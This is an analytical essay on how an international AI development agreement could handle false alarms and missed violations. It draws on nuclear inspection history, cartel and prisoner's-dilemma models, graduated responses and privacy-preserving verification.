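**The German atomic bomb.** The United States began work on the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues thought this improbable, though some worry lasted until the first test. In late 1944, an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Americans carried on anyway and tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the German threat, said in 1947 that had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The American fear was reasonable given what the Americans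 knew in 1939, and the countries were at war, with no agreement to break.

The terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. In November 2002 the UN Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and offered it a final chance to comply. UN inspectors then visited hundreds of sites without finding the stockpiles that the American and British governments said were there. On March 7, 2003, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, estimated that the remaining work would take months. A US-led coalition invaded less than two weeks later. The American team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

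The Security Council's finding was well founded, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and its latest declaration was incomplete. But the claim about existing stockpiles rested on national intelligence, including one defector's invented story about mobile weapons laboratories. The claim was easy to believe because Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before 1991. A past violator is therefore more likely to face a false alarm than other countries, even if it has stopped cheating.

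**Kumchang-ri.** Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and other help from the United States. American officials later suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri might hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the clues: tunnels and pipelines in satellite photographs, dams that could have supplied cooling water, and a military construction crew that had also built North Korea's main nuclear complex. The suspicion alone nearly ended the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, some members of Congress threatened to cut off the money for the oil.

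The Clinton administration didn't declare a violation. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the United States was concerned about what the site might become but had not said it was already a problem. North Korea first asked for $300 million for access, then agreed to a visit in talks that ended in March 1999. Fourteen Americans went in May, measured and filmed the tunnels for parts of three days, and found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) gives the official conclusion that the site did not violate the agreement. A second visit a year later confirmed that conclusion.

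Clearing one site did not rule out violations elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002 the United States accused the country of running a separate secret program to enrich uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. The accusation was therefore probably at least partly true, although American agencies were unsure in 2002 how advanced the program was. The response to it still ended the monitoring and the agreed freeze on North Korea's plutonium program. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

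On June 12, 2025, before that year's strikes on Iran, the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. The resolution, which DW quoted, concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon, and governments disagreed about whether it was. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one, while Israel's prime minister said in June that Iran could have one within a year and perhaps within months. They were partly answering different questions, because Iran had enough highly enriched uranium to produce the material for a bomb quickly but would have needed longer to build the weapon itself. How close Iran was remains unsettled, so the case isn't a proven false alarm.

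Iran answered the resolution by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in later. The IAEA stopped its verification work because of the attacks (IAEA, 2025). When its board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran canceled an agreement on how to resume inspections (Davenport, 2025). A year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agency could no longer verify what had happened to the near-weapons-grade uranium. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but had not let it inspect (Reuters, 2026).

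| Case | Was the claim a finding under an agreement? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb | No, a wartime estimate with no agreement | The United States built and used the bomb |
| Iraq, 2003 | The breach was; the existing stockpiles were not | Invasion; searchers found no stockpiles |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | No, a suspicion that an inspection dispelled | The agreement survived for three more years |
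| Iran, 2025 | The safeguards breach was; closeness to a weapon was not | Strikes; inspectors lost access to the bombed sites |

Under an agreement, a false alarm is a formal finding that a party committed a violation when it had in fact complied, and none of these cases fits that definition. In Iraq and Iran, there was a narrower finding about cooperation and a much larger claim about weapons, and governments used force over the larger claim. The same could happen under an AI agreement. Inspectors might correctly report that a country had miscounted its chips, and its rival might treat this as proof of a covert project.

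### Asking, opening up and punishing

Defenders of a low threshold for accusations reply that an inquiry isn't an attack. The Kumchang-ri case supports this, since the United States asked to see the site before saying that the site broke the agreement. But American and North Korean negotiators were discussing the site in December 1998, about five months before the visit. A delay that long would use up more than half of the nine-month response window in the earlier example of a 21-month breakout.

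They also point out that an innocent country can open its sites to inspectors. This works well for an empty tunnel but less well for a data center full of chips, where inspectors have to work out what the chips have been computing. It also can't show that no other site exists. Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002, but they didn't have time to finish. Opening a site protects an innocent country only if the accuser is willing to wait for the result and believe it.

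The hardest reply to answer is that an agreement doesn't deter cheating if it never punishes anyone. If a government ignores every alarm that might be false, its rival can cheat and blame the alarm on faulty equipment.

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The members agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone cheats and when demand is weak. In the model, whenever the price drops below a set level, every firm abandons the limits for a fixed period, which starts a price war, and then returns to them. This threat deters all cheating, so every price war punishes firms for weak demand, and they all know it. They must still carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable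 if they forgave low prices.

The same reasoning can be applied to an AI agreement with Gan's payoffs, used here as payoffs for each period of a repeated game. Cooperation is worth 2.5, cheating 3.2 and racing 1.0, and the countries value each period 10% less than the one before. An alarm catches 57% of violations, and each alarm leads to a race for a fixed number of periods, after which cooperation resumes. The shortest race that deters cheating depends on the false-alarm rate:

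| False-alarm rate per period | Length of race needed | Share of time that innocent countries spend racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 period | 1% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 29% |
| 30% | 5 periods | 60% |
| 35% | 24 periods | 89% |

In the second row, a country that cheats gains 0.7 in the current period but raises its chance of punishment from 20% to 57%. A country loses about 2.12 units of cooperation in a two-period race, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.37 × 2.12, or about 0.71, which is just enough to deter it. Once the false-alarm rate passes about 35.3%, even an endless race is not enough to deter cheating. No country cheats in any row, so every race in the table punishes two innocent countries.

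Some punishment of the innocent may therefore be unavoidable when the evidence is noisy. But the cartel's solution is far more dangerous in a race to build AI than in a price war. Countries that have raced for a year can't return to their old capabilities as easily as firms can return to their old output. A country that cheats might also win outright, rather than just make extra money for a while as a firm would. And a race to build AI could kill people, unlike a price war. If each period of racing had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, countries that spent 12 of 20 periods racing would have a 46% chance of catastrophe.

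However, the calculation does not require the punishment to be a race. With a 20% false-alarm rate, any penalty that harms the accused country by about 2.1 units would deter cheating as well as a race would, and a wrongly accused country could suffer it without either side restarting its AI program.

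## How can an agreement make both errors less costly?

Negotiators can reduce the harm from both false alarms and missed violations by giving the parties more time, better evidence or milder ways to respond. If the evidence stays the same, moving the decision threshold makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

The earlier example with monthly intelligence reports gives a sense of how much time and evidence are worth. The country has a nine-month response window, and at the end of it restarts its AI development if the probability of a violation has passed 79%:

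| Change | Reports before the deadline | Chance of acting in time if the rival cheats | Chance of a false alarm if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 48% | 0.3% |
| Six more months in the window | 15 | 61% | 0.1% |
| A second, independent source | 18 | 74% | 0.1% |
| Both | 30 | 95% | 0.1% |

### More time and better evidence

The six extra months could come from a longer breakout time. The agreement can lengthen it by lowering the ceiling on permitted models, leaving fewer chips unmonitored or limiting research. Scher and colleagues propose all three, while leaving people free to use current, safe AI applications.

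Gan compares several ways of slowing down a follower that would otherwise catch up in 12 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Halving what it copies from the leader adds 2.9 months, because copying supplies most of its early progress. These results favor better security over tighter chip controls, though Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost. They also count against Plan A's policy of publishing all research. Slower chip production would help too, since cooperation in Gan's main example lasts until month 18.9 if computing power doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three.

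A faster response would widen the window just as much. Governments could decide in advance which chips and staff would return to research, and allies could agree on sanctions beforehand. But a country's ready list of chips and staff also shortens that country's own breakout time, and its rival may see the list as preparation for a violation. Letting monitors watch the reserved chips would reduce this problem.

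To get better evidence, the parties need sources that don't fail in the same ways, such as a power meter and an engineer who works in the building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, where they could examine hardware and question employees.

Resident inspectors can't see undeclared sites. For those, an agreement can include challenge inspections, in which one party demands to visit a place it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Allowing a set number of visits each year without a stated reason would make them more routine.

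### A separate threshold for each step

A graduated response gives a country that suspects a violation options between ignoring it and restarting its AI development. The country starts with a low-cost, reversible step and goes further only as the evidence gets stronger. Each step has its own cost if the suspicion is wrong (F) and its own benefit if the suspicion is right (M), so each has its own decision threshold, F ÷ (F + M).

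Suppose a country puts the probability of a violation at 10%. With Gan's payoffs, it would need to be 79% sure before restarting. It could instead ask for an inspection that catches 80% of real violations and wrongly accuses a compliant party 1% of the time, and restart only if the inspectors report a violation. The inspection costs the country 0.01 units, compared with 1.5 for a race started by mistake and 0.4 for a real violation that it ignores:

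- F = 0.01 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.025
- M = 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.31
- threshold = 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.31) = 7.5%

The country should ask for the inspection, even though its suspicion is far too weak to justify a race. A finding of guilt would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 90%, and a clean result would lower it to about 2%.

The same method gives a threshold for every other step. In this table, the values for the query, the limited restart and the sanctions are invented:

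| Step | Cost if the other party has complied | Benefit if it has cheated | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Inspection | 0.025 | 0.31 | 7.5% |
| Limited restart | 0.15 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Sanctions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Full restart | 1.5 | 0.4 | 79% |

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry a private query, though neither government has said it would. In a limited restart, a country would move some chips and engineers back to research for a fixed period without training anything above the agreed ceiling. If the suspicion proved right, the country would already have completed part of its response, and if not, it could return the chips to their customers.

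The steps take time, and a violator has an incentive to delay them. If each of the first four took two months, they would take up eight months of the nine-month response window. The agreement therefore needs a deadline for each answer and a rule that a party that misses one faces the next step. Deadlines of a few days, like those in the MIRI treaty, would leave most of the window for the response.

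### Forgiving mistakes

Some accusations will be wrong even after an inspection, and the parties then need a way back to cooperation. Researchers study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. A player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat. A well-known strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It works well until somebody makes a mistake. If both players use it, they then take turns punishing each other, and another mistake can leave them both cheating permanently.

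Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested two remedies in computer tournaments where players sometimes cheated by accident. A generous version of tit for tat, which lets some offenses pass, did very well against players that hadn't adapted to such accidents, but a contrite version did better against players that had. A contrite player that has cheated by accident doesn't hit back when punished, so cooperation resumes quickly.

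An AI agreement could use both generosity and contrition. Generosity would mean overlooking a small discrepancy in a chip count the first time it appeared. To show contrition, a government would report a company that had accidentally trained too large a model and accept a temporary cut in its permitted chips.

But contrition works only if the players agree on who made the mistake, and after a false alarm they don't. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that contrite tit for tat is vulnerable to errors in perception. *Don’t Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) describes how it fails. The accuser believes the other side cheated and punishes it. The accused knows it cooperated, so it regards the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliates. Each side then waits for the other to apologize, because each believes the other is at fault.

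Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament with a 10% chance of accidental cheating and a 10% chance of a player mistaking cooperation for cheating. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 5 points a round and unbroken conflict 2. Pairs of contrite players averaged 2.17 points, barely more than unbroken conflict, while pairs using a strategy named after the paper's title averaged 3.89. This strategy punishes, but returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment, or once the other side has retaliated against a punishment, regardless of who started the conflict. Herrera and Kydd think the United States and China behaved somewhat like this after the violence at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The two never agreed on who was to blame, but resumed cooperating after punishing each other for a limited period.

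This suggests that penalties in an AI agreement should end on a fixed date and shouldn't depend on a confession. The results apply less well to a violation that could be decisive, because each game in the tournament lasted 200 rounds and one loss hardly mattered, whereas a single successful AI breakout might settle the outcome. The forgiving strategy also did worse than the contrite one against a player that always cheats, scoring 1.67 compared with 1.99. Forgiveness is therefore safest for small discrepancies early in a dispute, when there is still time to find out whether they are part of something larger.

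### The Iran deal's snapback

The parties to the 2015 Iran deal agreed on a penalty in advance. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, it included a "snapback" procedure. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, all of the sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't stop the sanctions from returning.

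Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 28. A month is a very short response delay by diplomatic standards, but the three governments were complaining of breaches that had begun in 2019, so deciding to use the procedure took much longer than the procedure itself. One likely reason is that snapback restored every old sanction at once, which was out of proportion to a small breach. It was also due to expire on October 18, 2025, so the three governments eventually had to use it or give up the option.

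Snapback offered little protection against false alarms, because a mistaken complaint would have restored sanctions as automatically as a correct one. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly every other Council member replied that a country outside the deal had no right to do so, and the attempt failed. That objection would not have stopped a country still in the deal. Even unused, snapback discouraged foreign companies from investing in Iran, so Iran gained less from complying.

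The return of the sanctions didn't restore compliance either. The deal allowed Iran to treat new sanctions as a reason to stop keeping its commitments, and China and Russia rejected the restored measures. The problem would be even worse in an AI agreement between the United States and China, since either country could ignore sanctions that depended on its consent. An automatic penalty would have to use something the accuser controls, such as access to its market or exports of its chips. The penalty would also be safer if it started small and lapsed unless an inspection confirmed the charge.

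### Plan A's threat to destroy computing power

In *AI 2040*, by Larsen and five co-authors, the parties deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centers. The plan also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, so that no developer has much of a lead to exploit.

Unlike restarting, this response would stop or slow the violator's project, which helps even if the main danger is that people lose control of the AI. But the accuser can only destroy what it can find. Fear of losing its declared data centers might well deter China from starting a covert project on hidden chips. If the United States carried out the threat and China retaliated, however, most of the world's known AI chips could be destroyed, and the hidden project might then be the largest one left.

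The threat is also dangerous if the accusation is false. A country can lift sanctions or end a limited restart, but nobody can quickly rebuild a destroyed data center, and companies and the public would lose everyday services. If each side planned to attack with cyberweapons that ran in its own data centers, the side that struck first could also prevent the other from striking back. An innocent country that expected a false accusation would have a reason to attack early. Missiles on submarines would survive a first strike, so they would create less pressure to act on weak evidence, but using them would risk a war.

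### Matched safety research

To make complying more attractive, Gan proposes that each country commit to the same safety research, which inspectors would verify along with the pause. In the version Gan models, the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply, and returns to its own smaller program if the agreement ends. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe over a three-year pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

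Gan then applies the same 32% cut to the 10% risk assumed in the agreement game when both countries cooperate, lowering it to 6.8%. The value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to about 2.6, while the values of cheating, racing and waiting stay the same. Cheating becomes less tempting, so a 27% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it, down from 32%. The countries also have more to gain from the agreement and would pay for more monitoring. Together these changes reduce the shortest workable catch-up time from 6.89 months to 5.44, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

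Most of that extension depends on carrying over the percentage cut in risk rather than the cut in percentage points. The simulated fall is only 0.7 points, and each point off the assumed risk adds about two months, so subtracting 0.7 points from 10% would extend cooperation by about a month and a half. The extension also disappears if verifying the research makes monitoring more than 27% more expensive.

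Matched research makes violations less likely, but it makes a false alarm slightly worse, because the countries would lose a more valuable agreement. With Gan's payoffs, the decision threshold for restarting rises from 79% to 80%.

It also requires rivals to inspect, and perhaps share, each other's work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that such cooperation can advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. In a looser arrangement, each country would do its own research and share its safety test results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would benefit, since the next advance in testing may well come from China. This arrangement would be easier to start, but neither side could be sure that the other was doing its share.

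### Why inspections have a security cost

Better evidence that a country is complying usually requires more access, but what inspectors see may also help their government attack that country. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff is why arms control is so rare. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, and attributes this to political choice.

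In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody had to visit the site, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, though this wasn't the only dispute.

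An invented example shows roughly how much the four extra visits could have helped. Suppose seismographs picked up 100 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 31% chance with seven. If better seismographs cut the unexplained tremors to 20, including the same five tests, three inspections would give a 60% chance, so improving the instruments would have helped more than adding four inspections.

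Daley doubts that AI offers such an easy solution. A data center is large and visible, like a missile silo, but the same chips may serve customers, laboratories, spies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how a company trains its best models, or how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival can combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until it has AI that can extract more from them.

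Daley describes a cycle that could follow, in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents stressed that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

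The security cost can also undo the case for an inspection as the first step. An agreement would presumably give both parties the same rights, so a country that demands an inspection has to expect one in return. If the return inspection exposed secrets worth 0.1 units, the threshold for an inspection in the example above would rise from 7.5% to 37%. Gan's monitoring cost of 27 units counts only resources. Cooperation becomes impossible from the first day if that cost exceeds 47 units, so a security cost of just over 20 units would prevent the agreement.

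### Checking compliance without seeing everything

Engineers have partly solved a similar problem for nuclear warheads. A device can measure a warhead behind a screen and show the inspector only whether it matches an agreed template. A comparable check could work for AI training. The data center would record a cryptographic fingerprint of its work at regular intervals. An inspector would later pick a few intervals at random, and the operator would repeat that work on a sealed machine. The machine would show only whether the results matched the fingerprints. Cryptographers can go further with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why.

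Daley calls the general requirement "filterability". Inspectors should receive the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley says this doesn't establish that a full system would hold up against a hostile state. Such a system also wouldn't limit what a rival learns from its own satellites and spies.

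These methods aren't ready for a treaty. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, in the newsletter Amodo. Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, say the two countries would need to trust the research behind the tools as well as the tools themselves. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together. As a precedent for such joint work, an international group of seismologists and other experts tested ways to monitor a nuclear test ban long before governments agreed on one, but the process took two decades. Daley instead wants short cycles of testing, which could begin with each country running its own exercises.

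Even perfect privacy would help only with declared sites. Harack and colleagues treat proving a negative, such as the absence of hidden clusters, as a separate challenge from secrecy. Searching for hidden sites would still take intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are among the most intrusive methods. To reach an agreement within a year or two, governments would have to rely on those methods and on resident inspectors, and accept that their rivals would learn some of their secrets.
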